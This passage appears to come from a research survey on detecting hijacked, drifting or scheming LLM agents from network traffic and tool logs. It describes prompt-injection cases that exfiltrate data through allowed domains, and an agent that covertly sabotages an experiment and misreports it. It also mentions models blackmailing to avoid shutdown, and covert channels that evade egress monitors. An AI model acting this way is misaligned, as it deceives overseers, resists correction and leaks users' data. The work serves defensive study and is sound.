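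Some attacks were hard to find even when detectors could read the content. In one test, the best graph network caught 87% of attacks that changed both arguments and responses but only 37% of the 57 that changed arguments alone. Replacing one file name with another barely changes the meaning of the text, even if the new file is confidential. The same kind of network scored only 0.762 on a second dataset, ATBench, which has shorter sessions and subtler attacks.

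The high scores on RAS-Eval may also be partly due to content-aware detectors learning to recognise one language model's writing style. All the attacked sessions came from that model, while the benign sessions came from eight models. Zavrak showed that the content-blind features could not identify the model, but did not rule out that the content features could.

The detector needs the complete session, so it can support an investigation afterwards but can't interrupt an attack. It also needs labelled examples of attacks, although it reached an AUROC of 0.800 on RAS-Eval with only 10% of the labels. Pretraining the network on benign sessions did not reliably improve the results.

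### Content as a shortcut

In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) tested whether such detectors recognise hijacking or only features of the datasets. They also studied rare attacks and unfamiliar tools. One of their two benchmarks, AgentDrift, contains 12,536 synthetic sessions in areas such as email and banking. It is separate from the *Agent Drift* stability index.

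Content-blind detectors did much better on AgentDrift than on RAS-Eval. One that used ten simple features, such as the number of calls and the length of responses, had an AUROC of 0.830 on AgentDrift. Adding the number of calls to each tool raised this to 0.879, and a detector that also used the order of calls reached 0.936. One likely reason they did worse on RAS-Eval is that many of its attacks only change the content of existing calls, which these detectors don't read, whereas hijacked agents in AgentDrift often take extra actions.

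But much of the content-blind signal came from the length of the tools' responses, which were unusually short in attacked sessions. Abbasi and colleagues think they were short because of how a language model generated the data. Response length is also an unreliable clue because an attacker who writes the injected text can influence it. When the researchers altered that length, the recall of the detector using features and tool counts fell from 77% to 3%. They did not check whether the altered injections would still have hijacked an agent.

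A detector that read the full text scored 0.999 on AgentDrift, but it too relied on peculiarities of the data. For example, the token "2026" appeared in 74% of benign training sessions and only 5% of attacked ones. Removing all digits barely changed the score, so no single clue explained it. On the other benchmark, AgentDojo, a rule that searched for five fixed phrases from the injections scored 0.998. A real attacker would have no reason to use those phrases.

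The detectors that Abbasi and colleagues trained on AgentDrift all scored between 0.47 and 0.52 when tested on AgentDojo, about the same as guessing. The full-text detector scored 0.520, compared with 0.996 when it was trained on AgentDojo instead. Zavrak did not run this kind of test, so the high scores on RAS-Eval might not carry over to another organisation's agents either.

AlignmentCheck, a monitor that uses a general-purpose language model, transferred much better. It reads the user's request and the agent's actions so far, then judges whether the latest action serves a goal the user did not set. It doesn't read the tools' responses, which contain the injected text. With no training on either benchmark, it scored 0.930 on AgentDojo using an open-weight model and 0.934 using Claude Sonnet 5.5. On AgentDrift, the open-weight version scored 0.856, slightly below the content-blind detector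 that used features and tool counts.

These results suggest that comparing an agent's actions with its assigned task works better than training a classifier on examples of attacks, at least when the agents and tools differ from those in the training data. The comparison requires readable requests and tool calls, and AlignmentCheck must run a language model for every step, which would take far more computation than counting calls.

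## False alarms when misbehaviour is rare

Most tests of detectors contain far more misbehaviour than an organisation would expect to see in practice. Malicious runs made up almost a tenth of ANT's test set, and altered tools made up about 95% of ShieldNet's. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of detectors for compromised or anomalous agents and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. None of the eleven evaluations varied this share. A detector that does well in such a test can still produce mostly false alarms when misbehaviour is rare.

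### From error rates to precision

Let r be a detector's recall, f its false positive rate and b the base rate. Out of N tasks, bN involve misbehaviour, and the detector flags rbN of them. The other (1 − b)N tasks are benign, and it flags f(1 − b)N of those. Dividing the correct flags by all the flags gives the precision, and N cancels out:

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

By Bayes' rule, the fraction of alarms that are correct (the precision) is rb / (rb + f(1 − b)), where b is the fraction of cases that are misbehaviour, r is the fraction of misbehaviour that raises an alarm, and f is the fraction of normal cases that raise one. When misbehaviour is rare, 1 − b is close to 1, so precision depends on how f compares with rb. If the two are equal, about half the alarms are false.

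People often ignore how common a condition is when they interpret a test result, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates it with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, a person who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being sick.

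Axelsson then considers a small computer installation that produces 1,000,000 audit records a day. Two intrusions a day affect ten records each, so b is 0.00002. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Lowering its recall to 70% reduces precision to 58%, but raising its false positive rate to 1 in 1,000 instead reduces precision to about 2%. Axelsson concludes that false alarms, more than missed attacks, limit a detector's usefulness.

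The rates in this example are assumptions. Axelsson found no experiments on how many false alarms security staff will tolerate, but studies of operators in power stations, mills and ships suggested that most would stop trusting a system if half its alarms were false.

### A day with 100,000 tasks

Deep Fingerprinting, the classifier of encrypted traffic that did well on ANT, had a recall of 0.85 and a false positive rate of 0.011. If an organisation ran 100,000 agent tasks a day and one in 1,000 involved misbehaviour, the classifier would flag 85 of the 100 misbehaving tasks and about 1,099 of the 99,900 benign ones. Its precision would be about 7%, since only 85 of the 1,184 flagged tasks would involve misbehaviour.

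ShieldNet, which reads decrypted traffic, wrongly flagged 0.8% of benign runs when it judged each run separately. Yuan and colleagues don't give its recall for single runs, but its F1 of 0.995 implies about 99%.

| Detector | Base rate | Correct alerts a day | False alerts a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Fingerprinting | 1 in 1,000 | 85 | 1,099 | 7.2% |
| Deep Fingerprinting | 1 in 10,000 | 8.5 | 1,100 | 0.8% |
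| ShieldNet | 1 in 1,000 | 99 | 799 | 11.0% |
| ShieldNet | 1 in 10,000 | 9.9 | 800 | 1.2% |

ShieldNet's higher recall makes little difference to its precision. With a recall of 85%, its precision at the higher base rate would still be 9.6%.

The ShieldNet figures are optimistic because the table assumes one tool call per task, but ShieldNet judges each call separately. If a benign task makes 20 calls and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.992²⁰, or about 15%. At that rate, ShieldNet would flag roughly 15,000 benign tasks every day. The true number would depend on which tools the agents use.

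Deep Fingerprinting's false positive rate is also very uncertain because it comes from two false alarms in 189 benign runs. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3% to 3.8%, or 290 to 3,800 false alerts a day. At a base rate of one in 1,000, precision could therefore be anywhere from 2% to 23%.

Even at a precision of 7%, the alerts help investigators find misbehaviour. Reviewing the 1,184 flagged tasks would uncover 85 cases, whereas a random sample of the same size would contain about one. But at ten minutes per alert, the review would take nearly 200 hours, or a full working day for about 25 people.

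*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studied four years of network alerts at an American supercomputing centre. The centre's nine-person security team faced 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, about 0.01% of which were associated with successful attacks. Software handled some of the alerts without human involvement. Four of the 11 successful attacks in that period could not be detected from the alerts.

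Nearly half the alerts were "benign triggers", in which the system correctly detected an event that had a legitimate explanation. Security staff interviewed for *99% False Positives*, by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, also attributed most false positives to benign triggers. An agent whose job is to scan a network would cause many benign triggers, no matter how accurate the scan detector is.

Nobody has a good estimate of how often agents misbehave. The closest evidence comes from OpenAI, which monitored tens of millions of trajectories from its own coding agents over five months. IT Brief UK reports that about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, or roughly seven a day, and that many of these came from deliberate tests. No real conversation triggered an alert at the highest severity level. These counts exclude any misbehaviour the monitor missed. The monitor flagged every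 interaction that employees had reported separately, but those may have been easier to notice.

### Detectors of hijacked agents at low attack rates

Abbasi and colleagues measured how detectors of hijacked agents behave when attacks are rare. Their detectors read records of tool calls instead of packets, but the arithmetic is the same. The synthetic sessions in AgentDrift cover 103 tools in five areas of work. The test used 831 attacked sessions, 600 benign ones and 225 "hard negatives", harmless sessions that are easy to mistake for attacks. The researchers fixed most of the thresholds on training data, then calculated what would happen if 2% of sessions were attacked:

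| Detector | AUROC | Attacks found | Precision | Alerts per 1,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten simple features | 0.830 | 79.5% | 5.4% | 294 |
| Features and tool counts | 0.879 | 77.1% | 7.6% | 203 |
| Features and order of calls | 0.936 | 68.2% | 23.8% | 58 |
| AlignmentCheck, open-weight model | 0.856 | 84.7% | 7.3% | 233 |
| AlignmentCheck, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.817 | 87.4% | 5.4% | 324 |
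| Full text | 0.999 | 76.3% | 100% | 15 |

The detector that achieved an AUROC of 0.879 would still raise about 12 false alerts for every correct one. At an attack rate of 0.1%, its precision would fall to 0.4%.

Precision also depends on the mix of harmless sessions. The detector using features and tool counts flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions but 39% of hard negatives. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would therefore be 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if they were all hard negatives. An organisation whose agents often send money or delete files might have many hard negatives.

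New tools made some detectors much worse. The researchers simulated new tools by hiding tool names during the test. With every name hidden, the AUROC of the detector that used the order of calls fell from 0.936 to 0.674, and its false positive rate rose from 4.5% to 73.7%, because its training data had included no unknown tools. The detector based on the ten simple features, which do not include tool names, was already the better of the two when about half the calls were to unfamiliar tools. Replacing a random fifth of the tool names with "unknown" during training kept the order-based detector's false positive rate between 5% and 7%.

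Thresholds can also fail when agents do kinds of work that were missing from the detector's training data. One detector converted the text of each step into numbers that represent its meaning, so new tool names were not a problem. In unfamiliar areas of work, its false positive rate still rose from 0.1% to as much as 10.6%, and in one area its recall fell to 34.5%. An organisation can reset a threshold using its own unlabelled sessions, but this limits the number of alerts without making the detector better at ranking sessions. With a threshold reset this way for a 2% attack rate, the detector using the order of calls found only 12% to 27% of attacks.

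No detector worked well on both benchmarks, AgentDrift and AgentDojo. The full-text detector was the only one in the table with a precision above 50%, but it failed on AgentDojo, which contains recorded runs of five commercial models. AlignmentCheck transferred much better but still raised many false alarms. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged 88.3% of hijacked sessions and 3.8% of benign ones on AgentDojo, which gives a precision of 32% at a 2% attack rate and about 2% at one in 1,000. The 32% figure is uncertain, with an interval of 20% to 59%, because AgentDojo had only 392 benign sessions. Some of the false alarms occurred because the model refused to answer, which the monitor counts as an alert. On AgentDrift, the same version flagged 31.3% of benign sessions.

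### Stricter thresholds and grouped alerts

An organisation can work out the highest false positive rate it can tolerate from its alert budget, the number of alerts its staff can investigate in a day. If the budget is 100 alerts for 100,000 tasks and one task in 10,000 involves misbehaviour, the false positive rate must stay below about 0.09%, roughly a twelfth of Deep Fingerprinting's rate.

Raising the alarm threshold lowers the false positive rate but also misses more misbehaviour. Suppose a detector has Deep Fingerprinting's error rates, and its scores for benign and misbehaving tasks are normally distributed with the same spread. Raising the threshold until half the alarms are correct would reduce recall from 85% to about 52% if one task in 1,000 is misbehaving, and to about 23% if one in 10,000 is. Real scores may not follow this pattern, so the organisation would have to measure the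 loss in recall.

Grouping combines related alerts into one case. In an attack that Yang and colleagues reconstructed, an intruder broke into one server and used it to scan other machines and guess passwords. This caused more than 1,000 alerts, which an analyst could have investigated as a single case.

Grouping alerts helps much less when the false alarms are unrelated. Suppose 5,000 agents each do 20 tasks a day, with a false positive rate of 1.1% per task. Opening one case per agent reduces 1,100 false alerts a day to about 990 cases, because most agents with an alert have only one. Requiring three alerts before opening a case reduces this to about seven false cases a day. A compromised tool that misbehaves in all 20 tasks would still almost certainly lead to a case, but a hijacking that affects one task would lead to one less than 2% of the time. In practice, there would probably be more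 than seven false cases, because an agent with an unusual job may cause several false alarms a day.

Grouping alerts by campaign could still catch some of those brief hijackings. If one malicious web page hijacks 50 agents for one task each, their alerts may all involve the same unfamiliar destination. But a popular new software library could produce the same pattern.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies", which wait for more alerts before acting, because acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring them all makes the detector useless. However, waiting gives a hijacked agent more time to send data out. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) repeats a broader criticism that automated tools for sorting alerts are "end of pipe" solutions, because they handle the excess alerts without fixing the imprecise rules that cause them.

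### A cheap filter and a closer review

Another approach is to run a filter that uses little compute on everything, and a check that uses more compute on whatever the filter flags. Anthropic does this in Claude Code's auto mode, where classifiers decide whether an agent's action may proceed without the user's approval. The company had seen its agents take harmful actions that users had not intended, such as uploading an engineer's GitHub access token to an internal computing cluster.

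gu-log (2026) summarises Anthropic's tests. On 10,000 real tool calls, the filter alone wrongly flagged 8.5%, and the full system only 0.4%. But on 52 real cases of agents overstepping their instructions, the filter missed 6.6% and the full system missed 17%. The closer review therefore dismissed about 95% of the false alarms along with about 11% of the correct ones.

If one tool call in 1,000 were harmful, these rates would give a precision of about 1% for the filter and 17% for the full system. The closer review would examine about 8,600 of every 100,000 calls. These classifiers use the agent's actions as input, so a filter limited to encrypted traffic might perform quite differently. The closer review can't recover anything the filter misses, so the filter needs high recall even if most of its alarms are false.

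People could do the closer review, but their attention may decline over a long series of false alarms. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that the classifiers blocked actions at a steady rate regardless of session length. This is evidence that the classifiers were consistent, but it doesn't show that their decisions were correct.

### Measuring a low false positive rate

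AUROC averages a detector's recall over all false positive rates, including those that would overwhelm a security team. Recall at a fixed low false positive rate, such as 0.1%, is more useful to an organisation that can investigate only a limited number of alerts. Abbasi and colleagues recommend reporting precision at several attack rates, describing the mix of harmless sessions and setting thresholds without using the test data.

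Showing that a detector has a low false positive rate takes many benign runs. If it raises no false alarms in n independent benign runs, the 95% upper limit on its false positive rate is about 3/n. Five of the classifiers tested on ANT raised none in 189 runs, so their false positive rates could still be as high as about 1.6%, or about 1,600 false alerts a day in the earlier example. The full-text detector had perfect precision on AgentDrift because it raised no false alarms in 825 harmless sessions, but at an attack rate of one in 1,000 its precision could be as low as about 15%.

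Showing that the false-alarm rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 benign runs without a false alarm. Li and colleagues spent $2,176.50 collecting ANT's 3,114 runs, or about 70 cents each, so 30,000 similar runs would cost roughly $21,000. An organisation could use its agents' everyday traffic instead, but someone would then have to check whether each flagged run was benign.

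## What injection, goal drift and scheming leave in traffic

When an agent misbehaves, something first leads the model to choose a wrong action, and that action may or may not require a connection. A traffic monitor can detect the misbehaviour only if the agent's requests differ from those it would have sent anyway. Injection, drift and scheming have different causes, so they tend to change traffic in different ways and at different times:

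| Misbehaviour | Likely change in traffic | When it appears | A case with no distinctive trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | A new destination, or an upload the task does not need | After the agent reads untrusted text, sometimes several steps later | Planted text makes a shopping agent recommend one brand |
| Goal drift | A gradual shift in the mix of requests, or expected requests that never come | Over many steps or several tasks | An agent sends a hospital's patient list in a different order |
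| Scheming | Often none, or a rare connection | At a moment the agent chooses | An agent swaps a file on its own machine |

### A sudden break after untrusted text

*DriftNet* (2026), which presents a detector of hijacked agents, describes how a successful injection usually unfolds. The run begins normally, the agent reads the planted text partway through, and its later steps serve the attacker's goal. On the network, this would appear as a download, a model call that sends the downloaded text to the model provider, and then a request that does not fit the task. A monitor can therefore look for new destinations or unusual uploads after an agent reads an outside email or web page.

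An injection does not always cause a clear break in an agent's traffic. According to *DriftNet*, an agent may continue with ordinary steps before following the planted instruction, follow it for two steps and then recover, or notice it and refuse. A refused injection involves the same download as a successful one, so an alarm based only on the download would also go off for failed attacks. Abbasi and colleagues also include attacks meant to stop the agent from finishing its task, which might show up in traffic only as missing requests.

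In December 2026, a developer encountered a real injection from a cloud provider. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that Alibaba Cloud's command-line tool worked normally for about an hour and then began returning errors. Some responses contained 7,153 bytes of English text addressed to the agent using the tool. The text included requests for the computer's login name, its public IP address, and the agent's model, task and instructions, none of which the developer's queries required. Alibaba Cloud said that frequent calls from an agent had triggered a measure against suspected abuse, and that it would stop sending such prompts. The developer supplied none of this information, and there is no evidence that any other agent did.

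If an agent had complied, the theft would have been hard to see. Cornelißen (2026), in *Alibaba-CLI schickte Agenten Prompt Injection*, reports that the text told agents to send the details to another path on the same Alibaba domain. A decrypting proxy might then have logged something like this made-up record:

```
02:10:04  GET   cloud.example/storage      200    1.8 kB in
02:10:09  GET   cloud.example/databases    error  7.2 kB in
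02:10:31  POST  cloud.example/(new path)   200    3.5 kB out
```

An analyst could notice that the agent uploaded data to an unfamiliar path 22 seconds after an unusually long error message. Flow records would probably show nothing unusual, because the agent had been contacting the same address for an hour and all three requests might share one connection, whose byte count would grow by a few kilobytes. An allowlist would let the upload through because the agent needs that domain to do its job. Checking certificates would not help either. The developer found that the responses came over a connection with the provider's valid certificate, which confirms only where the text came from, not that it is safe to follow.

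Attackers can also collect stolen data through a third-party service that the agent is allowed to contact. Willison (2026) describes an attack on Superhuman's AI email assistant, in which text planted in one email made the assistant send the contents of dozens of others to an attacker's online form. Some of these emails contained financial, legal or medical information. The form was on a Google domain that Superhuman's rules allowed the assistant to contact, so a log of domain names would have shown only that the assistant contacted Google. The text of dozens of emails might have been more data than the assistant usually sent there, but a single stolen password would not be.

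Some injections need no extra request. Like the model that approves the wrong CV, a shopping agent persuaded by planted reviews to recommend one brand may send the same traffic as usual.

Both Zavrak and Abbasi et al. tested detectors on records of tool calls, so their results do not show how often an injection causes a break visible in packets. ANT's recordings do not show this either, because its malicious agents received their abusive tasks directly from the prompt.

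### A slow change in the mix of requests

Goal drift can begin when an agent's context, the text it can see while working, fills up with material that favours another goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured this for four models from 2024 in the stock-trading simulation described earlier, where news and messages put pressure on agents to follow a competing goal. Let φ_b be the share of the available budget that an agent puts into stocks serving its assigned goal when there is no pressure, and φ_e the share under pressure. The drift score is

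drift through actions = max(0, φ_b − φ_e)

An agent that invests 80% of its budget in the right stocks without pressure and 60% under pressure scores 0.2.

The models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when the prompt plainly stated that the goal was profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when the goal was low emissions. Prompts that told the agents to pursue only the assigned goal reduced drift considerably. With these prompts, the best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. The newer models that Menon and colleagues tested mostly resisted such pressure.

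The score depends on what the agents bought, and a network monitor could see that only by reading the orders. The simulation had no real broker, so it produced no trading traffic.

Arike and colleagues also measured drift through inaction. The agent pursues a temporary goal, then has to return to its main goal and sell the stocks that no longer fit. Menon and colleagues found that several newer models invested new money in the right stocks but kept the old holdings. In traffic, this would appear as missing sell orders, which a monitor could notice only if it knew they were due.

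Drift may also leave the number and timing of requests unchanged. Menon and colleagues ran a second simulation in which agents had to place insured patients first in an emergency-room queue, while messages and patient deaths created pressure to rank patients by severity instead. They scored drift as the number of patient pairs in the wrong order, divided by the largest possible number of such pairs. In a real hospital, a drifting agent might send the same names to the same server at the usual times. The only difference would be the order of the names, which encryption would hide.

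The evidence that a coding agent has drifted may be a single line of code. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave agents 12 programming tasks and a standing instruction, then added code comments containing arguments against the instruction. In one experiment, the instruction was to save time by reusing an earlier login check instead of repeating it before sensitive operations. GPT-5 mini complied at first, but its violation rate reached 100% by the ninth task. In another experiment, the violation was a change to one setting that controls whether a program anonymises user records.

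The researchers found these violations by searching the code for fixed patterns. A network monitor would have recorded an agent calling its model and receiving code, as in any programming task. The traffic might change later, when somebody runs the program. For example, repeated login checks would probably cause extra requests to an authentication server, but those requests would come from the program, perhaps weeks after the agent had finished.

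Drift is easier to detect when an agent's tools contact different services. Fernandez (2026), in *From Admission to Invariants*, simulated an agent whose choice of tools shifted over 300 steps:

| Tools | First 50 steps | Last 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Two for reading and querying | 72% | 26% |
| Two for writing and sending | 20% | 70% |
| Two classed as risky | 8% | 4% |

Every call was permitted, so a system that checked each one against fixed rules reported no violations. Fernandez also used a score that compares recent behaviour with behaviour recorded when the agent was authorised. Across several experiments, this score detected drift within 9 to 258 steps of its onset. Fernandez had programmed the shifts, so the experiments show that a statistical test can find changes of this size. They don't show that real agents drift this way.

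The cumulative-sum test described earlier suits a lasting shift, but *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) points out that an agent may return to its task for several steps before drifting again. The test's running total would tend to fall during those steps, delaying the alarm.

An agent's requests also change for good reasons. A user may add a task, a website may go down, or the agent may discover that its first plan won't work. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* allows for this by defining drift against the set of all valid ways to do the task. Drift begins at the first step from which no valid way fits the rest of the run, so switching from one valid plan to another does not count. This definition is practical for processing an invoice, which may have a handful of approved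 procedures, but not for researching a question, because nobody could list every valid way to do that.

*DriftGuard* (2026) divides changes in an agent's actions into changes of tool, of arguments, and of the required calls or their order. A new tool might appear in traffic as a new destination and a new order as different timing, but encryption hides most arguments. *DriftGuard* also cautions that a changed action does not by itself show an effect on security or on the task. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes as an open problem how to distinguish drift from acceptable adaptation, such as changing priorities after new intelligence arrives. An analyst would need the task record to check whether the user changed the instructions shortly before the traffic changed.

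Monitors that read an agent's whole trajectory can detect goal drift fairly well. In *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026), a monitor that examined the agent's role, goal and evidence scored an F1 above 93% on every benchmark with either GPT-4o or Qwen3.5-9B, and it flagged at most 4.2% of benign runs. As of December 2026, no study on arXiv appears to have tested whether network traffic alone can reveal goal drift.

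### Covert actions that need no new connection

A scheming agent may avoid actions a monitor would notice. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues tested this kind of behaviour in a simulated AI laboratory (*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, 2026). The models played a research agent that had objected to an experiment and been overruled. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro considered cancelling the training job but noted in its written reasoning that this would alert the team. Instead, it replaced a file so that the job would run without making the intended change to the model under study. The job ran for three hours and logged a success, and Gemini did not mention the replacement in its report to the team.

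Gemini 3.1 Pro covertly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. Kimi K2.6 acted covertly in one of 20, and ten other models never did in 200 runs. These rates are weak evidence about real deployments, because the researchers had searched for scenarios that produced failures. Gemini also mentioned that it might be in a test in 12 of its 20 runs.

An agent can replace a file on its own machine without opening an outside connection. The training job would fetch the same data and take about as long as a run with the approved files, and the misleading report would be an ordinary message to the usual channel. Asking the agent directly worked better in this case. When the project lead asked whether the run had used the approved files, Gemini admitted that it had not.

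Bad advice may leave even less evidence. If an agent deliberately recommends a flawed design and an engineer builds it, the agent has sent only an ordinary reply.

Other covert or unauthorised actions need a connection, but often to a service the agent already uses. Lynch and colleagues recall experiments from 2025 in which models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. A monitor that cannot read email would have trouble telling a blackmail message from any other. In one of the 2026 simulations, GPT-5.5 found signs of fraud on a founder's laptop, sent details to a lawyer over Slack and later warned investors after the founder had told it to stop acting. The services would look normal, but activity after the order to stop would look suspicious if the monitor had a record of that order.

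Missing traffic can expose some false claims. If an agent says it has tested a remote service but the gateway has no record of a connection, the claim is probably false, provided the gateway covers every route to that service. The same check cannot show whether an agent read a file on its own disk.

Rare behaviour is also hard to study in advance, even when its trace would be obvious. *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026) describes a test by Cohere, a Canadian AI company, in which a Qwen model tried without prompting to upload a file to a server in Beijing. The test environment blocked the connection. *Cohere reports Alibaba's Qwen AI attempted to send data* (Radar Digital, 2026) says this happened in less than one in 100,000 evaluations and that the cause is unknown, so the incident is not evidence of scheming. At a rate of one in 100,000, testers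 would need about 300,000 independent evaluations for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. If an agent behaved differently whenever it suspected a test, more evaluations might never reveal the behaviour.

*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) proposes using outbound traffic to detect AI systems that have escaped human control. It argues that the most capable agents must call one of a few large providers for every step of reasoning, so traffic to those providers is the most reliable place to look. Such traffic might reveal a copy of an agent on a machine that should not be running one. But a scheming agent doing its assigned work calls the same provider as an honest agent, and an agent with a local model need not call a provider.

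Bollinger and colleagues based their framework on published work and 14 expert interviews. They acknowledge that nobody has validated it against a real incident. As with drift, no study on arXiv appears to have tested a traffic detector on scheming agents.

### How well any detector could do

Some misbehaviour goes undetected because the detector is poor, and some because the traffic contains too little evidence. A simple limit separates the two. Let P be the probability distribution of traffic records from benign tasks, and Q the distribution from misbehaving tasks. A detector flags some set A of possible records, so its recall is Q(A) and its false positive rate is P(A). The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of records:

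TV(P, Q) = max over all sets B of |Q(B) − P(B)|

Since A is one of those sets,

recall − false positive rate = Q(A) − P(A) ≤ TV(P, Q)

A detector that makes some decisions at random obeys the same limit, because its rates are averages over sets.

Suppose a monitor records only whether a task included a large upload. This happens in 10% of benign tasks and 40% of misbehaving ones, so the total variation distance is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. Only four fixed rules are possible:

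| Rule | Recall | False positive rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| Flag tasks with a large upload | 40% | 10% | 30 points |
| Flag tasks without a large upload | 60% | 90% | −30 points |
| Flag everything | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

More training data or a larger neural network cannot increase the difference beyond 30 points. If benign and misbehaving tasks produced large uploads equally often, the distance would be zero and no rule would do better than guessing.

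A monitor can get past the limit by recording more about each task. In the made-up cloud log, the injection barely changes the flow record, but the upload's method and path are unusual. Extra fields can increase the total variation distance but never reduce it, although a badly trained detector may still use them poorly.

Observing an agent for longer can also help. If a misbehaving agent misbehaves in every task and the tasks are independent, flagging any agent with at least three large uploads in ten tasks would catch 83% of misbehaving agents and wrongly flag 7% of benign ones. Slow drift can therefore become detectable even when each request is weak evidence. In Fernandez's simulation, the first and last mixes of tools have a total variation distance of 0.5 for a single call, and 50 calls together provide much stronger evidence.

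An agent that misbehaves rarely is much harder to detect this way. If a share s of its tasks contain something unusual and the rest look just like benign work, the total variation distance between its traffic and benign traffic is at most s for one task and at most ns for n independent tasks. For an agent that misbehaves in one task in 1,000, a detector's recall after 100 tasks can exceed its false positive rate by at most 10 percentage points. This is true even if the harmful action would be unmistakable on the network, because most sets of 100 tasks don't include one.

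Good test results are evidence that the distance is large, but a detector can fail even when it is. On ANT, Deep Fingerprinting's recall exceeded its false positive rate by about 0.84. This suggests that the benign and abusive traffic in that dataset were at least that far apart, although the true figure could be considerably lower because there were so few malicious runs. Four other classifiers missed all the malicious coding, but Li and colleagues found classifiers that did better on the same traffic, so a lack of evidence in the traffic doesn't fully explain those misses. Estimating the distance for drift or scheming would require recordings of agents that drift or scheme and of agents doing the same tasks faithfully.

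## Hidden messages and limits on outbound data

Someone who hijacks an agent may be able to hide stolen data in requests that look like the agent's ordinary work. If those requests follow the same distribution as ordinary ones, no detector can do better than guessing. A defender can still limit how much data gets out, because the amount of information a request can carry depends on how much the sender can vary it.

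### The freedom in a permitted request

An agent can usually do the same job with many different requests. It can word a search in several ways, send it now or a second later, and fetch pages in any order. If n requests would work equally well, the choice among them can convey up to log₂ n bits to anyone who sees the request and knows what each choice means. For example, eight acceptable wordings allow 3 bits, and 1,024 allow 10.

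Security researchers call such a route a covert channel. In 1973, Butler Lampson described the confinement problem, which is how to stop a program from leaking the data it works with, even through channels that nobody designed for communication. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) applies this problem to agents. An allowlist would not stop an ordinary-looking message to an approved service, and neither would a scanner that searches messages for recognisable secrets. No defence can prevent every leak from an agent that communicates, because the choice of whether to send a message already conveys one bit. Metere therefore tries to reduce the rate at which data can leak and to measure what remains.

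### Predicting web requests

The number of bytes an agent sends is a poor measure of how much information it could hide in its traffic. Borders and Prakash describe an experiment in *Towards Quantification of Network-Based Information Leaks via HTTP* in which half an hour on a social network produced more than 1.3 megabytes of requests, as much data as about 195,000 credit card numbers. Most of that data repeated earlier requests or followed from what the website had sent.

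*Quantifying Information Leaks in Outbound Web Traffic* (Borders and Prakash, 2009) presents a way to discount the predictable part of outbound web traffic. A monitor predicts each request from earlier requests, the server's replies and the rules of the web protocol. It then counts only the information in the timing and the edit distance between the predicted and actual requests, which is the size of the changes needed to turn one into the other.

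Borders (2009), in *Method, system and computer program product for comparing or measuring information content*, a patent application for the technique, gives the counting rules. The monitor lists the links on every page that the browser receives and runs the page's scripts to find links that they create. When a request matches a known link, the monitor counts 2 bits for the type of link and log₂ n bits for the choice among the n links of that type. It divides time into sixteenths of a second, so a request within three seconds of the last one could fall in any of 48 intervals, which takes 6 bits to specify. If someone follows one of 64 links on a page, the count is:

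| Part of the request | Bits counted |
|---|---|
| Headers identical to those of the last request | 0 |
| Type of link | 2 |
| Choice among 64 links | 6 |
| Timing, within three seconds of the last request | 6 |
| Total | 14 |

Borders tested the method on 507,505 requests from ten people over 30 days. The average request was 980 bytes, of which the method counted 15.8. Gzip, a common compression program, reduced the average to 132 bytes when given the same earlier traffic. It can remove repeated text but cannot work out which address a script will produce. In the webmail test, the later version of the method counted 7.8 bytes per request, compared with 73.3 for the 2008 version, which did not run scripts.

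The lower count makes smaller leaks visible. Borders added a 100-kilobyte leak, split into short bursts, to a day of ordinary browsing. The leak was barely noticeable in a graph of raw bytes but stood out in a graph of the counted bytes. The count is also an upper bound on how much information a hidden message could contain, however the sender hides it, provided the assumptions about timing are right.

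That bound still allows small secrets to leak. At 15.8 bytes per request, it averaged about 27 kilobytes a day for each of the ten people, enough for more than 600 passwords of 40 characters. The test also left out the contents of webmail messages to protect privacy, which made the traffic easier to predict. The monitor has to read the requests, and most web traffic is now encrypted, so an organisation using the monitor would need a decrypting proxy or a store of connection keys.

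### Requests written by a language model

Some of an agent's traffic should be as predictable as a browser's. An agent that fetches a paper usually takes the address from its search results, so a monitor can match the request to a link it has already seen. The agent's choice of tool may also be predictable. *SPORK* (2026), which tries to speed up agents by starting tool calls early, found that on five benchmarks Qwen3-32B could predict near the start of its reply which tool it would call next. A network monitor might predict less well because it would seldom have access to the running model.

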